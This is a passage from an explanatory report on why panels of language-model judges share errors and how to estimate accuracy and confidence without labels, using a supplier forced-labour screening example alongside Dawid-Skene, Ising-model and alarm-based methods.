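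Finally, all the models may read the same misleading or incomplete text. Of the ten questions that were hardest for the models in the Colombian study, two concerned a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and another depended on a court ruling issued after the models were trained. A supplier report that names the wrong factory will mislead any model that reads it, along with any person who reads nothing else. Checking the report against a second document might reveal the error, but adding a fourth model would not.

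### How many independent models a panel is worth

A standard formula from statistics converts correlation into a number of independent sources. If $n$ models score a case, each with error variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $r$, the variance of their average is:

$$\sigma^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right] = \frac{\sigma^2}{n_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

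The effective number, $n_{\text{eff}}$, is how many independent models would give an equally noisy average. With $r = 0$ it equals $n$, and with $r = 1$ it is 1 however many models there are. Fifteen models with a correlation of 0.4 have an effective number of 15 / (1 + 14 × 0.4), or about 2.3. Adding more models barely helps, since the effective number can't exceed $1/r$, which is 2.5 here.

Voting has a similar limit. In the mathematical model of *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), each panel member's verdict depends partly on a hidden factor they all share. If each member is right 80% of the time and the shared factor gives their underlying scores a correlation of 0.4, even an infinitely large panel gets about 9% of cases wrong.

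Kohli's nine models, with an average correlation of 0.39, are equivalent to only 2.2 independent models. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the sentence pairs, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Independent errors would have produced about 0.02%. The reference label was the majority view of 100 people, who were sometimes split, so some of these "errors" may be defensible readings. Split labels can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number of models was still only 2.0 on a different task with firmer labels. People share errors too, but apparently fewer. Kohli roughly estimates that ten human annotators are equivalent to four to six independent ones.

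Kohli also tested whether hard cases explained the correlation. He grouped the sentence pairs by how much the human annotators disagreed and calculated how well independent models would do within each group. The grouping accounted for only 7% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy expected under independence. Finer groups accounted for 13% to 34%, depending on the dataset. These figures probably understate the role of difficulty, since the sentence pairs that divide people are not always the ones that confuse models.

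The formula describes noise, meaning errors that vary from case to case, but not a bias that all the models share. Suppose nine models rate supplier risk from 0 to 10, and all score every supplier one point too low because the rubric's thresholds are too high. This error is constant, so it adds nothing to $r$. If the rest of their errors are independent, the formula gives nine full sources, and averaging cuts the noise to a third but leaves the average one point too low.

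Partly shared biases are nearly as hard to remove. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, calculates that averaging twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 reduces bias about as much as averaging 1.1 independent ones, although it cuts random noise to 29% of one evaluator's. The averaged score is therefore steadier than a single evaluator's but almost as biased. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that an error common to all evaluators cannot be identified from their scores and disagreements without an outside standard or further assumptions.

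An average correlation is also a poor guide to how often the whole panel fails at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that panels of three or more models can have the same accuracies and pairwise correlations but differ in how often every model is wrong. He then tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 maths problems. All 67 missed the same 17 problems, or 5.2%, while the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.3%. A few of the 17 may be mistakes in the answer key, as Bradley found elsewhere. If none are, no method of choosing among the models' answers could have scored above 94.8%.

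The supplier example has the same problem. In the dependent version, the models' errors on clean reports have a correlation of 0.47, so the three models count as about 1.5 independent ones. Someone who treated a unanimous mark as 1.5 independent marks would expect it to be right 56% of the time, but it is right only 40% of the time. The effective number is useful as a warning that a panel provides less independent evidence than its size suggests, but an organisation can't use it to calculate how far to trust a unanimous verdict.

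### When a diverse panel helps

Panels of different models work best when a problem has many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different developers independently solve each problem once, then used their most common answer to choose among twelve solutions by one model. On 674 olympiad maths problems, this method picked a correct solution 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a majority vote among the twelve solutions. Wrong answers to open-ended maths problems tend to differ from one another, while correct answers are all the same. On a set of 500 maths problems, all four models agreed on the same wrong answer only 0.4% of the time.

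The corresponding figure for MMLU-Pro was 14.3%. Liu argues that ten answer options force models to give the same wrong answers, but more options should make such matches rarer. The panel was also only 46% accurate on this test, although one member, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 85% on MMLU-Pro questions in Chen's tests. Liu's settings or grading may have caused many right answers to be marked wrong, which would make correct agreement look like shared error.

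Unlike an open-ended maths problem, a supplier report can receive only two verdicts, so any two models that are wrong about the same report must agree. An organisation can make agreement somewhat more informative by also asking each model to name the factory, the date and the sentence behind its verdict. Models that are guessing will then tend to give different details, but models that have all misread the same sentence will still match.

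Members of a panel should also be about equally good. *Quantifying Diversity of Thought* (2026), which draws on 767,520 multiple-choice answers, found that equal weighting helps when models have similar accuracy and different strengths. In a forensic task where one model was much better than its partner, combining them helped only when one of the two had a small weight, between 1/12 and 1/6. Chen found that a diverse panel beats a uniform one of the same quality, but that combining models rarely beats the best single model unless something in the question indicates which model to trust. Liu's result doesn't contradict this, because he mainly compared the panel with repeated attempts by one model, not with the panel's best member.

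It is often more useful to find a better model than a more different one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give an exact formula for how often two models accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the rate is:

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

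In the dependent supplier example, $p_1 = p_2 = 0.10$ and $\rho = 0.47$, so both models wrongly mark the same clean report 5.3% of the time. Halving the correlation lowers this rate to 3.1%, while halving both error rates instead lowers it to 2.5%.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models, partly by training simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal state whether it treats a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

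They also offer a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model separately judges a statement and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models both accept both statements, they must be wrong about the same one. A public body could do the same with "this report describes forced labour" and "this report does not describe forced labour". After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers. The rest were consistent mistakes, where both models accepted the false statement and rejected the true one. All 475 shared false alarms in the supplier example could be of this kind.

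### Documents with a common origin

Web pages that repeat the same report without checking it count as one source. Suppose a newspaper alleges forced labour at a factory and two trade sites republish the story unchecked. The trade sites would carry the allegation whether it was true or false, so their versions don't change the odds that it is true. If the newspaper's story is as strong a piece of evidence as one model's mark in the supplier example, the chance of a real problem after all three pages is 30%. Three independent stories of the same quality would have made it 96%. A site that checks allegations before repeating them does add evidence, but a reader has to know that it checks.

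To trace a claim, the reader checks what each page gives as its basis, such as an inspection, an interview, a court record or another publication. If it is another publication, the reader opens that one and repeats the step until the trail reaches someone who saw or measured what the claim describes. If a page gives no basis, an unusual figure, a quotation or a spelling mistake that also appears in an earlier page is a good sign of copying. The reader then groups the pages by where their trails end and counts the groups. Even separate trails may share an origin, as when two charities interview the same former worker. If a trail can't be followed, the cautious choice is not to count the page as an additional source.

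The evidence for a claim sometimes traces back to the source that made it. A risk database may list a factory because of a news article that relied on the database. Language models make this kind of circular evidence easier to create, because a model's score, once saved in a supplier's file, can be used months later as evidence by the next model. Reviewers who have already seen the score are not fully independent either. Recording the origin and date of every entry in the file makes circular evidence visible.

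*Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus* (2026) compares reading reports with reading the original record in an experiment that uses invented warehouse and software records. In ordinary reconciliation, a model sees three earlier assistants' reports, with a warning that they may be wrong, but cannot see the record. In verification, the system reads the record and copies its value. Each trial begins with 14 of 16 entries wrong, so a model that follows the majority of the reports will usually repeat the error. Reading the record avoids this if the record is right.

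Searching several databases does not guarantee that the evidence comes from separate origins. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) searched Wikipedia, the medical index PubMed and Google for evidence about each claim, then gave the sentences they found to a language model. They sensibly searched for the claim's negation too, because a search for a claim tends to return pages that repeat it. But Google can return the same Wikipedia article that the Wikipedia search found, and their duplicate filter compares the wording of sentences, so it would miss a paraphrase. The model was more confident when all three searches led to the same verdict, but it would also be more confident if all three had found versions of one original statement.

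Merging the three sets of evidence raised the largest model's accuracy on a set of disputed social and political claims to 57%, from 44% using Google alone. On LIAR, a set of political statements, merging lowered that model's accuracy from 42% to 32%, and all five models did worse than with Google alone. PubMed contains little about politicians' statements, so merging probably added irrelevant sentences. Google's lead may also be partly circular, because the LIAR labels come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and a web search can return PolitiFact's own verdict.

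In *Peerify*, Daghighfarsoodeh, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) had the same two models label 800 criticisms from peer reviews twice, once using the discussion between authors and reviewers and once using the scientific paper. The models labelled each criticism as supported, partially supported, not supported or undetermined, and a person settled the cases where they disagreed. The labels from the two kinds of evidence matched on only 175 criticisms, which the researchers treat as a high-confidence subset because the evidence was separate.

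Separate evidence is a better basis for confidence than a second model reading the same text, but here the two sets of labels matched barely more often than they would by chance. Two unrelated sets with the same label frequencies would have matched on about 163 of the 800, and kappa is about 0.02. Agreement was probably this low because the two kinds of evidence are about different questions. The discussion shows whether the authors accepted a criticism, while the paper often doesn't settle the matter. Of the labels based on the paper, 359 were "undetermined".

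### Why sources disagree

A reader who has grouped documents by origin should handle the remaining disagreements according to their cause, not by counting sources. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses five categories, one of which is for sources that don't conflict. Sources may give different answers that are all correct, as when two audits cover different buildings, and the reader should combine them. They may reflect a real dispute, such as whether a recruitment fee amounts to debt bondage, and the reader should report both views. One source may be out of date, and the reader should use the newer one. Or a source may be false, and the reader should ignore it.

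Models are only moderately good at telling the categories apart. The best model that Khatri and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash, chose the same category as the human experts for 70% of 406 search queries, each with about nine results. The full collection had only five cases of false information, too few for a test, so the researchers created more by taking 96 queries on which the sources agreed and rewriting one result for each to state a plausible wrong answer. Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled 52% of the altered sets as containing false information, along with 3% of the originals. In 28% of the altered sets, it overlooked the planted source and reported no conflict at all.

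Failing to detect false sources is a serious weakness in supply-chain work, where, as Wang and colleagues noted, people often corrupt the data on purpose. The test was also easy in an important respect, because several correct pages contradicted the planted one, so counting pages would have given the correct answer. The reverse case is more worrying. Suppose eight pages copy a company's false denial and a ninth comes from an inspector who visited the factory. Counting pages favours the company by eight to one. Tracing the pages to their origins leaves one denial against one inspection, and the reader can then ask who was in a better position to know.

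## Estimating accuracy from the models' votes alone

A model's verdict can't be traced back to an inspector or a court record, as a web page's claim can, but an organisation does have a record of how its models voted on thousands of cases. Statisticians have worked since the 1970s on estimating each rater's accuracy from such a record, without an answer key. The basic idea is that raters who are usually right will usually agree, so one who often votes against the others is probably less accurate. This can work very well if the raters' errors are independent, but if they share errors, the estimates can be badly wrong without any sign of it in the votes.

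### The Dawid-Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed what became the standard method. They were working on patient records, which contain mistakes that nobody can check against the patient's true condition. The method starts with a guess at the true labels, then alternates between estimating each rater's error rates from the labels and calculating the most likely labels from those error rates.

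In the dependent version of the supplier example, all three models wrongly mark the same 475 clean reports and miss the same 50 concerning ones. The method runs as follows:

1. Guess the true labels. A majority vote is a reasonable first guess, and it puts 982 reports in the "concern" group and 9,018 in the clean group.
2. Estimate each model's error rates as if those labels were true. Each model marked 94% of the "concern" group and 5% of the clean group.
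3. Revise the labels, using Bayes' rule and these rates. A report with three marks now has a 99.9% probability of being of concern, one with two marks 74%, and one with a single mark 1%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the probabilities as fractional labels, so that a report with two marks counts as 0.74 of a concerning report and 0.26 of a clean one. Stop when the numbers no longer change.

Each round makes the observed votes at least as probable as before, under this model of where they come from:

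$$P(v_1, v_2, v_3) = \pi \prod_{j=1}^{3} s_j^{v_j}(1-s_j)^{1-v_j} + (1-\pi)\prod_{j=1}^{3} f_j^{v_j}(1-f_j)^{1-v_j}$$

Here $v_j$ is 1 if model $j$ marks the report and 0 if the model clears it, $\pi$ is the prevalence, $s_j$ is model $j$'s sensitivity, and $f_j$ is the share of clean reports it wrongly marks. The formula multiplies the three models' probabilities within each group, so it assumes conditional independence. It also assumes that every report has one true label and that no clean report is harder to judge than another.

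Under these assumptions three raters are enough, as Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, explain. If the models' errors are unrelated, any tendency to vote together must come from the truth that they are all partly detecting. For models $j$ and $k$, the covariance of their votes is:

$$C_{jk} = \pi(1-\pi)(s_j - f_j)(s_k - f_k)$$

Three pairs of models give three such equations, which show how the models compare in accuracy. The pattern of votes across all three models then determines the prevalence, and the share of reports that each model marks determines the remaining unknowns. In the original supplier example, where errors are independent, the method would recover the true 80%, 90% and 5%, apart from sampling error. *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) notes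 that researchers worked out these conditions only after 1979.

Even then, the organisation can't tell from the votes which group is which. If the names "concern" and "clean" were swapped, the same votes would fit a world in which 95% of the reports are of concern, and each model marks 10% of those and 80% of the clean ones. The organisation has to rule this out by assuming that its models beat chance, or at least that one particular model does. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) builds in this assumption by starting its search from error rates at which most raters are usually right. The assumption is normally safe for a whole collection of cases, but it fails for a type of case that the models mostly get wrong, like the procedural slips in the tutoring study.

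The method can work on real data. Hanada and Futami tried to improve an image model's probabilities for "animal" using photographs that three people had each classified, with the answers grouped into animals and vehicles. Adjusting the probabilities to match the people's average answers made them less accurate by the dataset's original labels, while using error rates from the Dawid-Skene method made them more accurate. They did not verify that the people's errors were independent. People looking at photographs may well share fewer errors than language models reading the same supplier report.

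### A perfect fit with the wrong answer

On the dependent supplier example, the method settles on these figures:

| | Truth | Dawid-Skene estimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sensitivity of each model | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity of each model | 90% | 95% |
| Prevalence | 5% | 9% |
| Unanimous marks that are right | 40% | 99.8% |
| Concerning reports that all three models clear | 51 | 0.1 |

Shared errors have raised the covariance between any two models' votes from 0.023 to 0.067, and the formula can only account for this by estimating that the models are more accurate. The method has found the reports that look concerning to these models, which are roughly the 450 concerning reports they can recognise and the 475 clean ones they all mistake for concerning. The 95% figures describe how good the models are at recognising reports in this combined group.

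A public body couldn't discover the mistake by checking how well the estimates fit the votes. Three models that each vote yes or no can produce eight patterns, and since the shares of the eight must add up to 1, only seven are free to vary. The method estimates seven numbers (one prevalence, three sensitivities and three specificities), which leaves no information in the votes for testing the fit. The true figures and the false ones both predict 792 reports with three marks, 190 with two, 1,294 with one and 7,724 with none. Collecting more reports would not help, because the shares would stay the same.

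A few unusual voting patterns would not fit, such as two models each tending to agree with the third but not with each other. Shared errors that push all three models towards the same verdict don't produce such patterns.

Adding a fourth model gives eight more free shares but only two more numbers to estimate, which leaves six shares for testing the fit. But if the fourth model makes the same shared errors, the method still fits almost perfectly, and a standard test on 10,000 reports would usually not detect a problem. The estimated chance that a unanimous mark is right would rise to 99.99%, even though the true chance would fall to 37%.

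Medical statisticians face the same problem when they evaluate diagnostic tests without a perfect test to compare them with. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets with four tests, two of which tended to give the same result in people with the disease. They fitted the model that assumes independence. Checks of overall fit detected a problem in only 65% to 74% of the data sets. Checks on individual pairs did much worse, flagging the correlated pair 10% to 12% of the time and the other two tests 50% to 65% of the time.

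The fitted model overestimates the accuracy of both correlated tests to account for their high agreement, and the mismatch then appears elsewhere. In one setting, it matched the correlated pair's agreement almost exactly (86% against an actual 87%) but underestimated the agreement between the other two (79% against 82%). The checks reliably found the right pair only in some settings where the independent tests were much more accurate than the correlated ones. The 95% intervals for the correlated tests' sensitivities contained the true value about 18% of the time overall. Larger samples made this false confidence worse, and with 5,000 patients the intervals contained the true value about 5% of the time.

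Adding models could not settle the matter, even in principle. With hundreds of models that all made the same shared errors, the votes would separate the supplier reports into four groups: 475 that every model marks, 450 that most mark, 9,025 that few mark and 50 that none marks. Someone would still have to investigate some of the suppliers to learn that the 475 reports are clean and the 50 are of concern.

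### Estimating the dependence as well

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, drop the independence assumption and estimate how the models' votes depend on one another. They use the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets, where neighbouring particles tend to line up. For a report with true label $y$, the probability of a set of votes is:

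$$P(v \mid y) \propto \exp\left(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} v_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} v_j v_k\right)$$

The number $h_j^{(y)}$ reflects how readily model $j$ marks reports whose label is $y$. The coupling $W_{jk}^{(y)}$ is positive if models $j$ and $k$ mark the same reports more often than they would if they marked independently. If every coupling is zero, this is the Dawid-Skene model. A simpler version uses the same couplings for concerning and clean reports, and it still classifies reports by a weighted vote, with weights that account for the dependence between models. In the fuller version the couplings differ, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence. If two models tend to mark the same reports mainly when the reports are clean, a mark from both is weaker evidence of a problem than two independent marks would be.

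A rule that assumes the models err independently can be badly wrong even when it uses each model's correct error rates. Balasubramanian and colleagues construct a case with three judges in which two vote yes and one votes no. Such a rule gives "yes" a probability of 97%, but the true probability is 4%. The case is artificial, since two of the three judges are wrong most of the time. But Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that, for some panels in which every judge beats chance, the rule still gets a fixed share of cases wrong however many judges are added. A rule that used the true dependence would make almost no errors on these panels once they were large enough.

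In the version for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Balasubramanian and colleagues tested the method with ten models on three tasks with known labels. Compared with a weighted vote that assumes independence, the fuller Ising model raised accuracy from 82% to 91% on the relevance of search results, from 69% to 79% on toxicity and from 74% to 80% on the quality of summaries. On summaries the simpler version did slightly better, at 81%. The average couplings were:

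| Pairs of models | Relevance | Toxicity | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both from Anthropic | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Both from Meta | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Both from DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| From different companies | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.11 |

Balasubramanian and colleagues say that couplings are consistently higher within a company than between companies. This holds in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is DeepSeek's models on summaries. The last row matters more for someone choosing a panel. On relevance, models from different companies were nearly as dependent as models from the same one, which fits Kohli's finding about model families.

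Gains of six to ten points are large, but an organisation without labels should expect less. In the earlier version of the paper, Balasubramanian and colleagues tuned the method's settings by hand "for best performance". If "performance" means accuracy, they needed labels for this tuning. The method also relies on its own estimates of the true answers to estimate the couplings. If it wrongly classifies the 475 shared false alarms as real concerns, the models' agreement on them will look like accuracy and add little to the couplings for clean reports.

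A small panel provides too little information anyway. With three models, the simpler version has 10 numbers to estimate and the fuller one 13, from the same seven free shares, so many different settings fit the votes equally well, including Dawid-Skene's false solution. The fuller version needs at least five models to have as many free shares as numbers to estimate. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, ran into this problem in veterinary testing, where adding terms for dependence left them without a unique estimate.

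Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, studied models of the same form on simulated medical data, with dependence patterns taken mostly from real studies of HIV, tuberculosis and a parasitic disease. When they specified which tests were dependent, the model's estimates were much better than those that assumed independence, though still uneven. When the model had to infer the pattern from the data, it did reasonably well if the tests were dependent only among patients with the disease, but it often failed to converge when the dependence was more complex. Medical researchers can often guess which tests will err together, for example because both detect the same antibody. An organisation that buys access to commercial language models rarely knows enough about their training to do the same.

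Because it has no labels, the Ising method assumes that models' votes depend on each other only in pairs, and that the split of cases that best explains the votes is the split between right and wrong answers. An organisation can partly test the first assumption by checking how well the fitted Ising model predicts votes on new cases. But a method can predict votes perfectly and still get the labels wrong, so Balasubramanian and colleagues' suggestion to also check the results on a small labelled set is sensible.

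### Separating quality from shared bias

In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume instead that several hidden factors influence all the models' scores. One is the true quality of the text, and the others are distractions such as length or style. Their method uses how the scores vary together to separate direct links between particular models from influences that many models share. It then splits the shared influences into factors and scores each text by the factor it treats as quality.

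We can't tell from the numbers alone which factor is quality. By default, Zhao and colleagues assume that quality causes the strongest shared variation in the models' scores. This would often be true of a good panel, but the organisation is trying to find out whether it is true of its own. If the name of a notorious region affects every model's score more than the evidence in the report does, CARE will treat the region's effect as quality and correct for the effect of the evidence.

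An organisation can partly check this by seeing what each factor correlates with. On a set of peer reviews, one of the factors that CARE treated as a distraction had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, a plausible source of bias. A clearer check, which Zhao and colleagues offer as an alternative to the default, is to identify the quality factor using a small set of human-rated cases. This makes the method much more credible, but it no longer works from the votes alone.

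Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 public datasets with panels of 11 to 20 small models. One version of CARE had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The headline result is that CARE reduced error by 26.8% compared with a majority vote on a set of chatbot answers, but the reduction is about 8% compared with the best alternative on that dataset.

One of CARE's two versions ranked first on five of the six datasets with two possible verdicts, but it was not always the same version. On SHP, a set of online answers, one version was right 70% of the time and the other 54%, compared with 63% for a majority vote. Someone without labels would have to choose a version without knowing which was better.

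In the same tests, using real language models, Dawid-Skene beat a majority vote on three of the six datasets, by between 3 and 11 points. On two others, where the models compared pairs of chatbot answers, accuracy fell from about 70% to 55%, barely better than guessing. Zhao and colleagues don't establish why. Shared errors are a likely cause, since models with the same bias would agree closely and the method would therefore rate them as accurate.

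CARE removed some shared errors that a majority vote could not. Language models sometimes accept an answer as correct when it contains only a phrase that suggests reasoning. When the answer was just "Thought process:", a majority vote accepted 67% of the cases and CARE accepted none. For the word "Solution", CARE reduced the rate only from 56% to 37%.

### Giving better judges more weight

Related methods rank items from pairwise comparisons, such as which of two summaries is better. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) jointly estimates each item's quality and how sharply each judge distinguishes good items from bad, and gives sharper judges more weight. This drops the assumption that all judges are equally good, but the method still assumes their errors are independent and leaves shared biases to future work.

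*Who can we trust?*, by Qian, Sun and colleagues, proposes a similar method and finds that its estimates of the judges closely track how rarely each judge's preferences form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An organisation can measure this without labels. But it measures reliability rather than accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer summary never produces a cycle, even when the shorter summary is better.

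### Alarms that need no labels

*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) aims more modestly to prove that something is wrong with the judges without estimating how accurate they are. The organisation first sets the accuracy it requires of each judge. Two judges who disagree cannot both be right, so a program can use their votes to check whether any possible answer key would let every judge meet that requirement. If none would, at least one judge falls short. The method doesn't assume that the judges' errors are independent, and in principle it never raises a false alarm.

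Suppose the public body requires each model to be right on 95% of the 10,000 supplier reports, which allows two models 1,000 errors between them. In the original example, any two models disagree on 1,870 reports, so they must have made at least 1,870 errors between them, and the alarm goes off. In the dependent version they disagree on only 989, and the alarm does not go off. Each model is wrong on 1,050 reports in both versions. The alarm fails in the dependent version because the models make more of their errors on the same reports.

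In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024), three language models graded a fourth one's arithmetic. Two of them, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo, disagreed too often for both to meet the requirement. Corrada-Emmanuel's later example uses 25 comparisons between chatbot answers, which GPT-4 and a group of researchers graded as a win for the first answer, a win for the second or a tie. Corrada-Emmanuel concludes that the two graders cannot both have been right more than half the time in all three categories.

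That conclusion appears to be mistaken. The published votes are compatible with an answer key of 3 wins for the first answer, 18 for the second and 4 ties. Under that key, GPT-4 would have been right on 3, 10 and 4 of these, and the researchers on 3, 18 and 3, so both would have been right more than half the time in every category. The principle still holds, but an organisation should test its alarm on cases with known answers before relying on it.

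An alarm also doesn't identify which model is at fault. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) compares such alarms to smoke alarms, which don't show what caused a fire or how to put it out. The proof also requires each case to have a right answer. For a judgment such as whether a comment is toxic, the alarm may show only that no single answer key suits both models.

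The organisation can treat a set of human labels as one more judge in the comparison. If two models agree with each other but not with the people, the alarm may then go off when it did not before. The alarm still cannot show whether the models or the people are wrong.

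## Confidence scores and how to tie them to agreement

An alarm can prove that a panel is failing, but it can't identify which of 10,000 verdicts to doubt, so organisations attach a confidence score to each verdict. People use the word "confidence" for at least four different quantities, only one of which is the probability that the verdict is right.

### Four kinds of confidence

Self-reported confidence is the number a model outputs when asked how likely its answer is to be correct. The model generates this number the same way as the rest of its text, so the number can be just as wrong.

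A language model writes in small units of text called tokens, and token probability is the probability it calculates for each token that could come next. If the model has to answer "concern" or "clean" and gives "concern" a probability of 0.97, it strongly favours that word, but this does not mean there is a 97% chance of forced labour.

The share of sources that agree is a simple count, such as three models out of three. A calibrated score is the chance that a verdict is right, so 80% of the verdicts scored 0.8 are correct.

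A model's stated confidence, its token probability, the share of models that agree, and the chance of being right can all differ for the same verdict. Suppose all three models in the dependent version of the supplier example mark a report. One of them might state a confidence of 0.90 and have a token probability of 0.99. The share of models that agree is 100%, but the chance that the mark is right is 40%.

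Nobody can calculate that 40% from the models' outputs alone. The Dawid-Skene method estimated it at 99.8% from the same votes. Adding stated confidence or token probabilities doesn't solve the problem, because a model may assign as much confidence to its mistakes as to its correct verdicts.

Without labels, a score can only rank cases from most to least doubtful, and even the ranking may be wrong. In the dependent version, ranking by agreement would put unanimous marks above two-to-one marks, even though the two-to-one marks are right more often.

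### How much a model's own confidence reveals

Researchers use AUROC to measure how well confidence scores rank correct verdicts above incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) had four openly available models choose the better of two chatbot answers, using 2,000 pairs from each of three benchmarks. Stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.50, no better than chance at separating correct choices from wrong ones. Token probability did better, at 0.66 to 0.80. Yet in ten of the twelve comparisons, stated confidence was closer on average to the models' actual accuracy than token probability was. A model that is right 75% of the time and always gives its confidence as 80% is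 only five points off, but a constant score can't show which answers are wrong.

These were 2024 models, and newer models' confidence scores may track their errors better. But even the strongest model of that period had the same weakness. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's stated confidence and token probabilities both overestimated how often people would agree with it.

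In the earnings-call study, Boustanifar and Mansouri tested whether models agree more when they report higher confidence. About 30% of the confidence values were exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths were between 0.70 and 0.95. When the researchers kept only the calls on which each model in a pair had confidence at or above its own median, the average correlation between the two models' scores fell from 0.52 to 0.48. With the strictest cutoff it was 0.33, but only six of the thirteen measures still varied enough to calculate it.

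This doesn't prove that confident scores are less dependable, because on climate and political risk the models were most confident about calls that they scored zero, and a correlation means little when nearly all the scores are the same. A milder version of this effect may have lowered the other correlations too. Six of the measures also shared one confidence figure because a single prompt covered them all. But even in a more direct test, the correlation between a model's confidence and its distance from the panel's consensus was only −0.08.

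Stated confidence is more useful on some tasks than others. In *Automated Quality Assessment for LLM-Based Complex Qualitative Coding*, Zhao and Liu (2025) asked five models to estimate "the risk that you will be punished if this prediction is wrong" and converted the answers into confidence scores. The correlation between these scores and accuracy was 0.43 when the models looked for extreme political bias in news articles, but only about 0.1 when they predicted Supreme Court decisions or sorted medical records by specialty. An organisation would need labelled cases to find out which of these tasks its own resembles.

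Token probabilities are not always available either. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, note that Anthropic's models and some reasoning models from OpenAI and Google don't expose them. Goh and Mueller work for Cleanlab, whose method instead has a model check extracted data five times under different instructions and averages the results. In their example, it gives a low score to an invoice date of 31 February. A model can catch that error by rereading the invoice, but it may not be able to tell that a supplier's report is false by rereading the report.

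Goh and Mueller present their scores as a way to find errors, not as calibrated probabilities. They describe companies that check the least trustworthy 1% to 5% of cases by hand and automate the rest. Such a company can use the ranking to decide which cases to check first, but not to establish that checking 5% is enough.

### A rule for agreement-conditioned confidence

An organisation without labels can still prevent a confidence level from rising higher than the evidence allows. Agreement-conditioned confidence is a level that is set or capped by how far separate sources agree. A simple rule might use the levels "low", "moderate" and "high", along with "insufficient evidence":

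1. Each model quotes the passage that supports its verdict. If no passage settles the question, the result is "insufficient evidence", however many models agree.
2. If all the evidence comes from one origin, confidence can be no higher than "moderate".
3. If at least two separate origins support the verdict and none contradicts it, confidence can be "high".
4. If rewording the prompt changes the verdict, confidence drops by one level.

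Three models that read the same supplier report count as one origin. The second and third steps limit how high confidence can go, so it can still be "low" when two separate rumours agree but are vague. Getting the same verdict from a reworded prompt does not raise confidence, because Kohli found that rewording left the models' errors almost as correlated as before.

The rule is too strict with a single strong source. Suppose inspectors who visit factories and speak to workers in private detect 90% of real cases and wrongly report a problem at 1% of clean factories. If an inspector reports a problem, the odds that it is real rise 90-fold, which takes the probability from 5% to 83%. Two independent sources, each as good as one model's mark, raise it only to 77%. Yet the rule caps the inspection at "moderate" and allows "high" for the two weaker sources.

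The organisation could raise the ceiling for inspections, but it would need confirmed findings from past inspections to show that they are this accurate. The lower ceiling protects a supplier from a hasty accusation, but workers may have to wait while the public body looks for a second source to confirm what the inspector saw.

The rule does better when the panel is unanimous but the evidence is thin. Suppose the only relevant sentence in a report is that the factory houses its migrant workers on site. All three models mark the report and give a confidence of 0.9. Counting votes would give this mark the highest confidence, but the rule caps it at "moderate". The right answer is probably "insufficient evidence", since many ordinary employers also provide housing.

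Models don't reliably flag missing evidence. In the tutoring study, all three models diagnosed a pupil's mistake from a transcript that had become unintelligible. A program can check that a quoted sentence appears in the report, but not that it settles the question. If models rarely flag missing evidence, confidence scores have to be limited mostly by the ceiling for a single origin.

The levels in this rule are ranks, so the organisation cannot attach a percentage to "high" until it checks how often verdicts at that level are right.

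### Doubt about "yes" is not evidence for "no"

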